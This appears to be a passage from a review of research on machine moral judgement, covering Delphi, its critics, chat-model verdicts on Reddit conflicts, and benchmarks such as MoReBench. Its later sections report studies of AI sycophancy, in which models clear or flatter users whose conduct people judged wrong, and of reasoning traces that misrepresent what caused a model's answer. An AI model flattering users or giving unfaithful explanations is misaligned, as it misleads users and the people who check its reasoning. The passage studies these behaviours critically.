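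Jiang and colleagues then trained a new version, Delphi+, with extra examples from Delphi's public demo. They selected 78,131 queries, of which about 59,000 concerned gender, race or other social identities. At least three crowdworkers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. When the crowdworkers disagreed, Jiang and colleagues kept the different answers in the training data. Delphi+ seems to be the model that other researchers tested on exceptions to rules under the name Delphi++.

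Delphi+ made errors on 0.7% of the original statements and 0.1% of those with "should". The table gives error rates for the original wording, from Jiang and colleagues' preprint.

| Statements about | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
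| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% |

The clearest improvement is for socioeconomic status, where the percentages fit a drop from 30 errors to 10 in 494 statements. For religion, they fit a rise from one error to two, which is too small to mean anything. With "should", Delphi+ made about 11 errors and Delphi made 15, also too small a difference to be sure of.

The absolute error rates are hard to interpret because the correct answer to every statement was "yes", so a program that agreed with everything would score perfectly. Adding false statements, such as "poor people have the right to steal cars", would show whether Delphi distinguishes real rights from invented ones. The test is more useful for comparing groups, since it uses the same 38 rights for each. But not every difference reflects prejudice against a disadvantaged group, because Delphi also made errors about wealthy,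 non-disabled and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people rarely mention these traits except to point out privilege.

The test also uses a different standard from the rest of the Delphi study, which counts an answer as correct when it matches the one people gave. If the annotators did give less weight to homeless people's rights, a model that reproduced their view would be descriptively accurate. Counting that as an error requires a normative standard, which the test takes from the Declaration.

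### Rawls's procedure

Jiang and colleagues justify using two standards by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. A philosopher would present many moral situations to many people, look for patterns in their judgements, and state these patterns as general principles that also apply to new situations. Looking for judgements that many people share was meant to filter out personal quirks and biases. Rawls never carried this out, and Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a large-scale version of it.

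Jiang and colleagues argue that the method is useful whatever morality turns out to be. If there are objective moral truths, refining common judgements might lead towards them, much as science began with ordinary observation. If morality is a human construction, the method still describes what people believe. It also reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, though they accept that some influence remains.

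The procedure can't correct a prejudice that most of the judges share. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls therefore argued that ethics must "work from both ends". People sometimes revise a principle that conflicts with firm judgements about cases, and sometimes give up a common judgement that conflicts with a principle of justice. Rawls called this reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only the half that starts from people's judgements. They present Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid, the version with written moral rules, as first steps towards adding the other half.

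Delphi doesn't fully achieve even the first half, because Rawls wanted the philosopher to state the patterns as principles that other people could examine and reject. Delphi stores its patterns in 11 billion parameters, and nobody can read a principle off them. This is also a problem for reflective equilibrium, because people can't revise a principle without knowing what it is. Delphi-Hybrid's readable rules don't solve this problem, because they come from Gert's theory and not from Delphi's judgements.

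Delphi+ is also a weak example of using a principle to correct a model. The researchers chose the topics of the new training examples with justice in mind, but crowdworkers supplied the verdicts. If those workers had shared Delphi's prejudices, the extra training could have reinforced those prejudices.

### Objections to the task, the data and the claims

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject the project more broadly in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They mainly criticise Delphi, but they direct several of their objections at ETHICS as well.

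One argument begins with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox has one weight, which anyone can check with a scale. Moral questions have no such check, so agreement among many people doesn't show that they are right. In parts of Europe, for instance, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the same views.

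A well-fitted model learns the spread of judgements, not just their average, so it can represent a minority view. That view is lost when the program prints only the most probable verdict. Showing the share of people who gave each verdict, as SCRUPLES allows, would fix this, but it would not answer the objection about prejudice.

Talat and colleagues also argue that a society's moral views develop through debate. Slavery ended partly because some people challenged a view that others took for granted. A program that gives a verdict without reasons gives people no reasoning to challenge, and it can't take part in the debate. Talat and colleagues call deriving norms from a fixed set of judgements "populism without democracy", and consider such programs unsafe however accurate they become.

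A related objection concerns conflicting judgements. A descriptive study should include them because people disagree. But if Delphi is in effect a normative system, as Talat and colleagues maintain, training it on conflicting views amounts to training it to contradict itself.

Their first objection to the data is to the choice of situations. A model can only generalise reliably if its examples represent the situations in which people make moral judgements, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that they do. One Reddit forum supplies all or much of the material for three of the five datasets in the Norm Bank. The people who post there, and the conflicts they choose to write about, limit what Delphi can learn even before annotators judge the situations.

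A short text is also a poor substitute for a situation. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean using a cheeseburger as the weapon or stabbing a person who is holding one. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made different choices when they read a moral dilemma than when they acted it out in virtual reality. They also complain that some labels reflect health advice or religious rules rather than moral judgements, as when Delphi answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon.

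The last objections concern the claims made for Delphi. The first version of the Delphi paper credits it with "strong moral reasoning capabilities" and the ability to reason about equity. Talat and colleagues reply that a program trained on pairs of texts and verdicts has no intentions and can't be held responsible for its verdicts. They worry that describing it in such terms hides who is responsible. The crowdworkers gave the original judgements but have no control over the new verdicts, and no single person holds the view the program expresses. If a company built the program into a larger automated system, someone harmed by a decision might struggle to find out which moral verdict was involved, let alone challenge it.

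### The authors' reply

Jiang and colleagues reply partly with the comparison described earlier to the World Values Survey, whose researchers publish a population's views without endorsing them. In the Delphi preprint, Jiang and colleagues add that their own aim is strictly descriptive. Some philosophers, including Rawls, think conclusions about what people ought to do can be derived from common judgements, but Jiang and colleagues say this would take further arguments, which they don't offer.

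This answers the charge that Jiang and colleagues treat the majority as morally right, at least for Delphi itself. It applies less well to Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid, which they built because they considered some of Delphi's verdicts unacceptable. That is a normative judgement, and they acknowledge that top-down constraints of this kind come from outside the data. They can therefore be right to call the original model descriptive even though the wider project is partly normative, as Talat and colleagues maintain.

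Jiang and colleagues accept that morality varies between cultures and changes over time. They suggest that researchers could train models on judgements from one country, one language or the whole world and compare the results. They think society should decide whether an application follows local or universal standards. Their journal article also cites research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. The high agreement between Indian annotators and the ETHICS labels fits this research. But shared norms mostly settle the easy cases, and a program can't rely on them when communities disagree.

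Jiang and colleagues also argue that doing nothing has drawbacks. Companies already use AI to screen job applications and drive cars, and these uses have moral consequences that regulation and human supervision can't fully control. Talat and colleagues' answer is a comparison with seat belts, which prevent injuries without understanding ethics. They prefer to reduce specific harms directly, for example by measuring and correcting bias in a language model, and leave moral decisions to people.

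That alternative also involves moral judgement, since someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful, but identifiable people make the decision and can explain it. The two sides disagree less about the use of Delphi itself than about the other issues. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions, and that society should debate whether any successor ever should.

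### Do the same objections apply to classical classifiers?

Most of these objections also apply to classical classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier trained on the Norm Bank would learn from the same American crowdworkers, Reddit conflicts and mixture of moral, medical and religious advice. It could not debate its verdicts either, and a majority prejudice in the labels would be just as wrong. Any objection to having a machine issue moral verdicts applies to both methods.

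Classical classifiers could also use the remedies for split votes. Logistic regression produces scores, as language models do, so it could use a Dirichlet output. It could also learn a personal adjustment for each annotator by treating the person's identity as an extra word. Lourie and colleagues tuned their simple classifiers only on majority answers, so SCRUPLES doesn't show how much these classifiers would gain from the full votes.

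Some objections apply more strongly to classical classifiers. A classifier that ignores word order loses even more of the situation that a text describes. It would also have more trouble with local customs, which depend on the combination of an action and a place.

Other objections apply more to language models. A program that answers a typed question with "it's rude" can easily seem like a moral adviser, whereas a list of word weights doesn't. People can also challenge a specific weight, such as 0.3 for the word "friend", although a weight is hardly a moral reason. Retraining a word-count classifier on entirely new labels replaces everything it has learned about right and wrong, but a language model fine-tuned on new labels may still reflect some attitudes from its pre-training text.

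## Do general chat models make moral fine-tuning unnecessary?

A general chat model can give a moral verdict without training on any moral dataset. If it agreed with people as often as a fine-tuned model does, nobody would need to collect a million judgements to build a program like Delphi. In the Delphi study, the fine-tuned model did much better than the chat models, but those chat models date from 2023 or earlier. Later chat models are moderately good at judging who was at fault in conflicts described on Reddit, though most are too lenient towards the narrator.

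### Delphi against GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with three of OpenAI's models on held-out examples from the Norm Bank. For Delphi and GPT-3, the score is the share of answers that crowdworkers found plausible, and the other scores appear to use the same scale.

| Model | First released | Solved examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 2021 | none | 92.8% |
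| GPT-3 | 2020 | none | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | up to 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | none | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | none | 79.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training and alignment do not enable a model to fully predict human moral judgement, and that developers need to teach morality explicitly. At the start of their article, they give a range of 60.2% to 79.5% for off-the-shelf models, which omits the best result, GPT-3's 82.8% with examples.

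Delphi had an advantage on this test because it had trained on more than a million other examples from the same sources, in the same formats. Some of those formats are odd, such as the reply "no, it's ok" to an automatically reversed rule. A model that has never seen this format could give a confusing answer even if it can judge the situation correctly.

GPT-3's results suggest that unfamiliar formats explain much of the gap. Thirty solved examples raised its score by 22.6 points, which closed 69% of its gap with Delphi. That is too few examples to teach a model much about right and wrong, but they can show it what an answer should look like.

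GPT-4 was well ahead of GPT-3.5 on most tests of general ability, but here it scored only 0.1 points higher, and both did worse than the older GPT-3 when it was given examples. Something other than a lack of general ability probably held them back.

The scoring method somewhat weakens this explanation, because a plausible answer could be marked correct without matching the exact label. Some of the 10-point gap that remains between Delphi and GPT-3 with 30 examples may therefore reflect real differences in judgement, or conventions too varied for those examples to cover.

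The claim that general training doesn't let a model "fully" predict human judgement is literally true, but Delphi doesn't fully predict it either. The comparison gives much less support to the claim that developers need a large moral dataset. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy by automatic scoring with about 1,400 training judgements, which suggests that a smaller one may be enough. To test whether a large dataset is necessary, researchers would need to give a current chat model the same solved examples and have new crowdworkers rate its answers alongside Delphi's, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

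### Moral themes in Reddit comments

In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) also compared prompted and fine-tuned models at detecting moral foundations such as care and loyalty. Their data was 16,123 Reddit comments, divided into three collections on different subjects. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa-large model on each collection and tested it on the others. They also asked a version of GPT-3, without giving it examples, whether each comment had moral content and which foundations it reflected.

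Their third method used a RoBERTa model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but had no training on moral labels. The researchers paired each comment with ten sentences of the form "This text conveys the moral values of loyalty", one for each virtue and vice. If P(follows) is the probability that the sentence follows from the comment, and P(neutral) is the probability that the comment neither supports nor contradicts it, the score is

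P(follows) / [P(follows) + P(neutral)]

The program assigns a theme to a comment if the theme's score is at least 0.5. The formula for the score leaves out the probability of a contradiction. For example, if the probabilities were 0.2 for "follows", 0.1 for "neutral" and 0.7 for "contradicts", the score would be 0.67, and the program would assign a theme that the comment probably contradicts. Even so, Bulla and colleagues found this small model competitive with GPT-3.

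They describe the fine-tuned models as remarkably effective on subjects they hadn't trained on, and report a new best result for the collection. Evidently, a fine-tuned model can keep its lead when the subject changes. But all the comments came from Reddit and were labeled under the same scheme, so this change was fairly small.

Larger changes can do more harm, as the poor transfer between some of the Twitter subjects showed. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of loss as a reason to use prompted models, which have no moral training set to overfit. The paper also mentions an earlier classifier that was trained on ordinary tweets and still worked on extremist forums, though less well.

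In their own experiments, the researchers prompted six models to label the same Reddit comments. GPT-4 did best, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-7B. This time all six beat the method based on whether one sentence follows from another. Newer models may not be the only reason, because the researchers had also improved their prompts since the earlier study. Results differed considerably between comments about everyday life and comments about politics. The ranking can guide the choice of a prompted model, but it doesn't show that any of the six beats a fine-tuned classifier.

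Ren and colleagues still described fine-tuned BERT as the state of the art for this task in 2026, although their experiments compare only versions of BERT. Fine-tuned models may have an advantage because the labels depend on how particular annotators used each category. In the tweets that Ren and colleagues studied, annotators marked care in 20.4% of their judgements but purity in only 9.3%. A model learns these rates during fine-tuning, whereas a model that is only prompted can use the general meaning of "purity" but has not learned how readily these annotators applied it.

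### Who was at fault?

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested chat models more directly in *Social Sycophancy*, using posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected 2,000 posts whose author the forum blamed and 2,000 whose author it cleared, and treated the top comment's verdict as correct. They then asked eight chat models for a one-word verdict on each post. The table shows how often each model was right, how often it cleared an author the forum blamed, and how often it blamed an author the forum cleared.

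| Model | Accuracy | Blamed authors it cleared | Cleared authors it blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 52% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 44% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65% | 56% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 34% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 65% | 21% |
| Average | 66% | 44% | 25% |

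GPT-4o and Gemini had similar accuracy but made opposite mistakes. When GPT-4o blamed an author, the forum agreed 91% of the time, but GPT-4o missed more than half of the authors the forum blamed. Gemini missed fewer than a fifth of the authors the forum blamed, but it also blamed almost half of those the forum cleared. The models differ mainly in how much wrongdoing it takes for them to blame someone.

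Cheng and colleagues tried to make the models stricter. Their most effective method, a sentence asking for direct advice even if it was critical, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 72% to 75%. Llama 4 Scout overcorrected, and its accuracy fell to 57%. It cleared only 8% of the posters the forum blamed, down from 34%, but wrongly blamed 77% of the rest, up from 38%. Asking models to reason step by step made nearly all of them worse.

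The researchers report that none of their methods, including fine-tuning on this task, beat Gemini's unaided F1 score of 0.72 for the "at fault" verdict. But F1 is misleading here because it favors harsh models. On a test where half the people are at fault, a program that blames everyone has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, higher than GPT-4o's 0.63. Not beating Gemini on this measure therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning failed.

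We can make a rough comparison with the fine-tuned transformers that Alhassan and colleagues tested on posts from the same forum. In their natural mixture, the forum had cleared 78% of authors. If GPT-4o made the same kinds of error at the same rates on that mixture, its accuracy would be

0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.48 ≈ 85%

and its Matthews correlation coefficient would be about 0.5. The fine-tuned models got 78% and a coefficient of at most 0.10. This suggests that a large chat model can pick up things about these stories that BERT and its relatives missed.

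The same calculation gives 71% for the average of the eight chat models and 59% for Gemini, both worse than clearing everyone. The estimate for GPT-4o may also be too high. Cheng and colleagues drew their posts from older public collections, so GPT-4o's pre-training text could include the original threads and their verdicts. Their 4,000 posts may also be clearer cases than a random sample would be.

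The models' mistakes were also related to the posts' wording. When the forum blamed a post's author, models were more likely than average to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and less likely if it mentioned a husband, boyfriend or mother. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the forum's own verdicts, and the models exaggerated it. A classifier based on word counts could learn the same pattern, but anyone could then find it by inspecting the classifier's weights.

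### Siding with the user

Cheng and colleagues see the cases where authors were wrongly cleared as a sign of sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. In one example, a visitor to a park without bins left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top comment blamed the visitor because people should take their rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o cleared the visitor and praised their intention to clean up.

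The models were also lenient when they could answer at length. In their free-form replies, they cleared 40% of the posters the forum had blamed, even though Cheng and colleagues counted any mention of wrongdoing as blame. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a higher average of 51% across the models it tested, based on 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster.

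These figures don't show that the models favour the user. A model that was lenient with everyone would produce the same numbers, and so would one that judged people in awkward situations less harshly than Reddit users do. To detect favouritism, researchers need to compare a model's verdicts on the same conduct when the user did it and when someone else did.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes close to this comparison. It compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluated an author's conduct independently with how they replied to the author. All seven changed from "at fault" to "not at fault" significantly more often than the reverse. The paper used McNemar's test, which counts only the posts where the two verdicts differ. If it made no difference who was asking, about 50 of every 100 changes would go in each direction.

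General leniency can't explain this result, because it would affect both verdicts equally. The wording of the prompt might explain some of it, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changes in instructions can reverse many verdicts. But the shift favoured the user in every model, and when users shared unpopular opinions, the models similarly moved towards agreeing with the user or taking no position.

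A chat model may therefore judge a stranger's conduct better than its user's. Anyone who uses one to label posts should probably present them as accounts by a third party and check the results against some human verdicts.

### Does post-training make verdicts worse?

Many researchers blame sycophancy on post-training with human ratings, because people like agreeable answers. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in three datasets used for such training. Across 1,404 requests for personal advice, the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, so raters seem to have favored a gentle tone more than agreement.

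*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In the table, "sample conversations" means supervised training on example requests and replies, and "ratings" means training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. All figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After sample conversations | After ratings | Final |
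|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice and conflicts | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
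| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

On personal advice, most of the increase in sycophancy came before the training on ratings, which raised the score for only one of the three models. Training on ratings raised sycophancy in four of all nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On questions about mathematics and medicine, the finished models gave up correct answers less often than the pre-trained ones, so post-training evidently doesn't increase every kind of sycophancy.

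Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion, and recorded the network's internal numbers once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the answer that disagrees. If a(p, c) is the list of internal numbers for question p with answer c, the average difference is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, agree) − a(pᵢ, disagree)]

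where N is the number of questions. They then measured how far the internal numbers for each training text pointed in the direction of v. For all three models, the four datasets with the highest scores were collections of sample conversations. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in that stage as in the training on ratings.

This evidence is weaker than the test scores because v may partly measure cheerfulness. The datasets with the highest scores contained many words such as "glad" and "pleased". Adding v to the models' internal numbers made the replies of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but barely changed OLMo 3's.

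Human ratings may also have had an indirect effect, because many of the sample conversations came from larger models already trained on people's preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace that influence in their study. All three of their models are also far smaller than the leading chat models.

None of this directly shows that post-training makes moral verdicts worse. The personal advice score leaves out the one-word verdicts. It combines emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, and a reply can comfort someone while still telling them they were wrong.

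Post-training may even help models answer moral questions that aren't about a particular person. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3 on the Norm Bank, and post-training is one of the main differences between them. If post-training does harm, it is probably when users ask about their own conduct. Fine-tuning on forum votes discourages leniency in those cases because it penalizes the model for clearing someone the voters blamed.

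### When a smaller model is the better choice

A fine-tuned model or a classical classifier can still suit someone with many labelled examples and a fixed set of labels. For example, a sociologist might want to classify a million Reddit comments to find out whether users have become quicker to blame each other over ten years. On such comments, Botzer and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT was 89.0% accurate and naive Bayes was 72.1% accurate. If speed matters more than accuracy, naive Bayes may be enough.

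Prompting a chat model takes more computation per text than running a word-count classifier. A chat model uses billions of parameters to process each token, while the classifier adds up at most a few hundred numbers for a typical comment. Cheng and colleagues needed 48 hours on a machine with one graphics card to run two of their smallest models on about 7,000 posts and questions.

The sociologist also needs the classifier to stay the same. If a company updates its chat model halfway through the project, a change in the model's leniency could look like a change in public morals. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a chat model's verdict on the same post can also vary from one run to the next, whereas a saved classifier normally gives the same text the same answer. Storing an open chat model on the sociologist's own computer prevents unwanted updates but doesn't avoid the cost.

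Researchers sometimes need to see why a program gave a verdict. The weights of a word-count classifier show this directly. A fine-tuned language model is harder to inspect, but researchers can make part of it readable, as Ren and colleagues did with the personal adjustments in their simpler model. A training penalty keeps the average adjustment over all annotators close to zero, so a positive adjustment means that someone chooses a label more readily than the average annotator.

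These advantages matter less when labels are scarce or when the texts are long stories about conflicts. Most simple classifiers learned almost nothing from the SCRUPLES anecdotes, even with more than 27,000 examples. For a few hundred such stories, a prompted chat model is probably the better choice. A small set of human verdicts can show whether the model is too lenient or too harsh.

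## Does a correct verdict show moral reasoning?

Two programs can give the same verdict on every test case for different reasons. Suppose program A excuses a broken promise when keeping it would have led to serious harm, and program B excuses one when the text mentions a hospital. If every good excuse in the test involves a trip to hospital and no bad excuse does, both programs score 100%. But they disagree about someone who missed a friend's wedding to pull a stranger out of a river, and about someone who missed it to eat at a hospital café.

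Adding random cases does little to help tell the two programs apart. If they disagree on 1% of situations, a random test of 200 cases has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including none of those situations. Even a huge test would put their scores only one percentage point apart, and labelling errors could hide a gap that small. To distinguish the programs, researchers have to pick cases on which the two rules disagree, so they need some idea of what the wrong rule might be.

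A verdict that differs from the label is hard to interpret too. Someone who gives loyalty more weight than most people do may reason carefully and still disagree with the majority.

### Reasons that may not explain the verdict

Researchers can also ask a program to explain its verdict. A classical classifier's only explanation is its word weights, and a low weight for "hospital" does not justify breaking a promise. A chat model gives the kind of reasons a person would give, such as a duty to help someone in danger, but those reasons may not have affected its verdict.

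Reasons that come after the verdict, like Delphi's phrases, cannot have influenced it, but reasons that come first can, because the model uses them as input when it writes the rest. Even then, the model may already lean towards one answer and produce reasons to suit it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that step-by-step explanations can misrepresent what caused a model's answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before answering.

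Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons influence its verdict by editing them. If a model has written that the person had to save a stranger, a researcher can replace this with a trivial motive and let the model continue. The written reason mattered if the verdict changes. An unchanged verdict may mean that the reason had no effect, though the model could also be relying on the original description, which still mentions the river.

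### What existing tests measure

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. It classifies the papers by dataset (the cases), behaviour (what the model had to do) and metric (how the researchers scored it). These are some of its counts.

| What the papers examined | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
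| Verdicts | 68 |
| Agreement of verdicts with reference answers | 52 |
| Justifications | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Weighing of the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Whether users can steer the model towards other moral views | 13 |
| Whether verdicts were reasonable, even if they differed from a reference answer | 10 |
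| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
| Whether the justifications really produced the verdicts | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues' main objection is that nearly all the papers used short scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details. The ETHICS story about Eric and the elevator, for example, contains little besides the running man and what Eric does about the door. A real Eric would also be thinking about his next meeting and might not notice the man. They call the ability to pick out what matters "moral sensitivity", and say that a curated scenario does 99% of this work for the model. They didn't measure that figure, but their point is sound. They would rather give models long, unedited records of what an agent sees and does, not just the moment of decision.

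The SCRUPLES anecdotes are a partial exception. The people who wrote them included plenty of irrelevant detail, but they had already singled out the conflict. The low scores of BERT and RoBERTa on these anecdotes fit the objection, but the scores may also be low because the anecdotes are longer and more divisive than the paired actions.

The survey reports no experiments, but its authors had already run two with other colleagues. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with lay people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the lay people on standard scenarios, but several did worse than people when the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This result supports the objection more directly than the survey does. The models might have done better on standard scenarios partly because those scenarios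 are more likely to be in their training text.

Snoswell and colleagues also object to treating majority verdicts as the correct answers, partly because these can contradict one another even if each person is consistent. Suppose three people agree that an act was wrong only if the person made a promise and had no good excuse for breaking it.

| | Made a promise? | No good excuse? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
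| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A program that matched the majority on all three questions would get a perfect score, even though its answers would contradict the rule that all three people accept.

They propose asking whether a model is reasonable instead of whether it is accurate. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Its justifications also have to be the real basis for its verdicts, so that people can predict how it will respond to the same considerations in other cases. This standard allows for disagreement, but people still have to use moral judgement to decide which verdicts are acceptable.

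### Marking the reasoning

In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. They collected 1,000 dilemmas, averaging 195 words. In 58.6%, the model advises a person, such as someone deciding whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the rest, the model must decide what to do itself. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, at least 20 for each, and a second expert reviewed each list.

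The criteria cover five things: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing the considerations against each other, giving helpful guidance, and avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). As the researchers describe it, reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and the reverse scores 0. This corresponds to

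score = 100 × Σ |wⱼ| qⱼ / Σ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and qⱼ is 1 if the reasoning meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the criteria for the meal are mentioning the friend's effort (+3), considering a kind but honest reply (+2), suggesting something specific to say (+2), and advising the person to mock the food (−3). An answer mentions the effort, suggests something specific to say and doesn't advise mockery, but never considers an honest reply. It scores 100 × (3 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 80.

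A blank answer would also get some credit because it avoids every negative criterion. Negative criteria carry about 10% of the total weight in the published distribution, so it would score about 10.

An open model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether each criterion is met. The researchers compared its decisions with an expert's on 7,176 response-criterion pairs. They calculated F1 separately for three models' responses and for the two types of dilemma, and the lowest of the five values was 76.3%. GPT-5 reached 77.5% at about 80 times the cost. GPT-oss-120b therefore makes quite a few mistakes on individual criteria. Many will cancel out in an average over thousands of criteria, but any systematic preference for one style of writing will not.

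The main results are for "thinking traces", the text that some models write before their final response. For several commercial models, the researchers had only a summary of the traces. On average, 14 models satisfied 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations, 53.6% for clarity, 47.9% for weighing, 50.1% for helpfulness and 81.1% for avoiding harm. (The article's text gives 41.5% for weighing, but the models' individual results average 47.9%.) A trace can avoid harmful advice by giving hardly any advice, so the high figure for avoiding harm is less impressive than it looks.

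### Bigger models and longer answers

Chiu and colleagues found that model size did not predict the MoReBench score, even though scaling laws describe how language models improve as their size and training data increase. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families they compared. The smallest model scored highest in the Claude, GPT-oss and Qwen families, and the middle-sized model scored highest in the GPT-5 and Gemini families.

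Trace length may explain much of this. Smaller models often write longer traces, and a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers therefore also calculated a score per 1,000 characters, based on average trace length. On this score, the largest model came first in every family except Gemini.

This correction probably goes too far. A 3,000-character trace that scores 60 drops to 20, below a 1,000-character trace that scores 30. The correction also inflates the scores of very short answers absurdly. Fifty characters of harmless filler would score about 10 before it and 200 after. The ranking by size therefore depends heavily on how one treats length, and neither score shows whether larger models reason better about moral questions.

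The researchers also compared models' scores on MoReBench with their scores on tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and the researchers conclude that such tests can't predict moral reasoning. With about 14 models, though, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce an observed value near 0.2, so the data don't rule out a relationship.

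A reasoning trace can also meet MoReBench's criteria without having determined the verdict. MoReBench measures whether certain considerations appear in the text and whether the text connects them, which gives more information than the verdict alone. Testing whether those considerations affected the verdict would still require the experiment with edited reasons.

### Are the low scores the models' fault?

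Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underestimates the models. The experts had to list everything that a good analysis might cover, while the models had to write an analysis, which can be good without covering everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore had the models write criteria too, and GPT-oss-120b checked how many of the experts' points appeared in each model's list. The table shows the percentage of the experts' points that each model included for 100 dilemmas, weighted by importance.

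| Model | Experts' points in the model's list | Score for the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. But a small model could also score well by listing twenty general points, such as "considers everyone affected" and "discusses long-term consequences", which would match many experts' criteria for almost any dilemma. Comparing each model's list with the experts' criteria for a different dilemma would show how much of the 81% to 89% comes from such points.

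Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, they also counted 5,748 points that only a model included and 2,542 that only the expert included, a ratio of 2.26. But 3,388 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or the limits of one's knowledge, such as presenting both sides fairly or separating facts from assumptions. Excluding these categories from both counts lowers the ratio to about 1.4. On consequences, harm and benefit, the models and the expert were nearly equal, with 878 and 917 extra points.

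Last, they argue that many of the experts' criteria are too specific. Under MoReBench's own instructions, each criterion should be one that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 flagged and rewrote criteria that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. After 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria (44%) were changed, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

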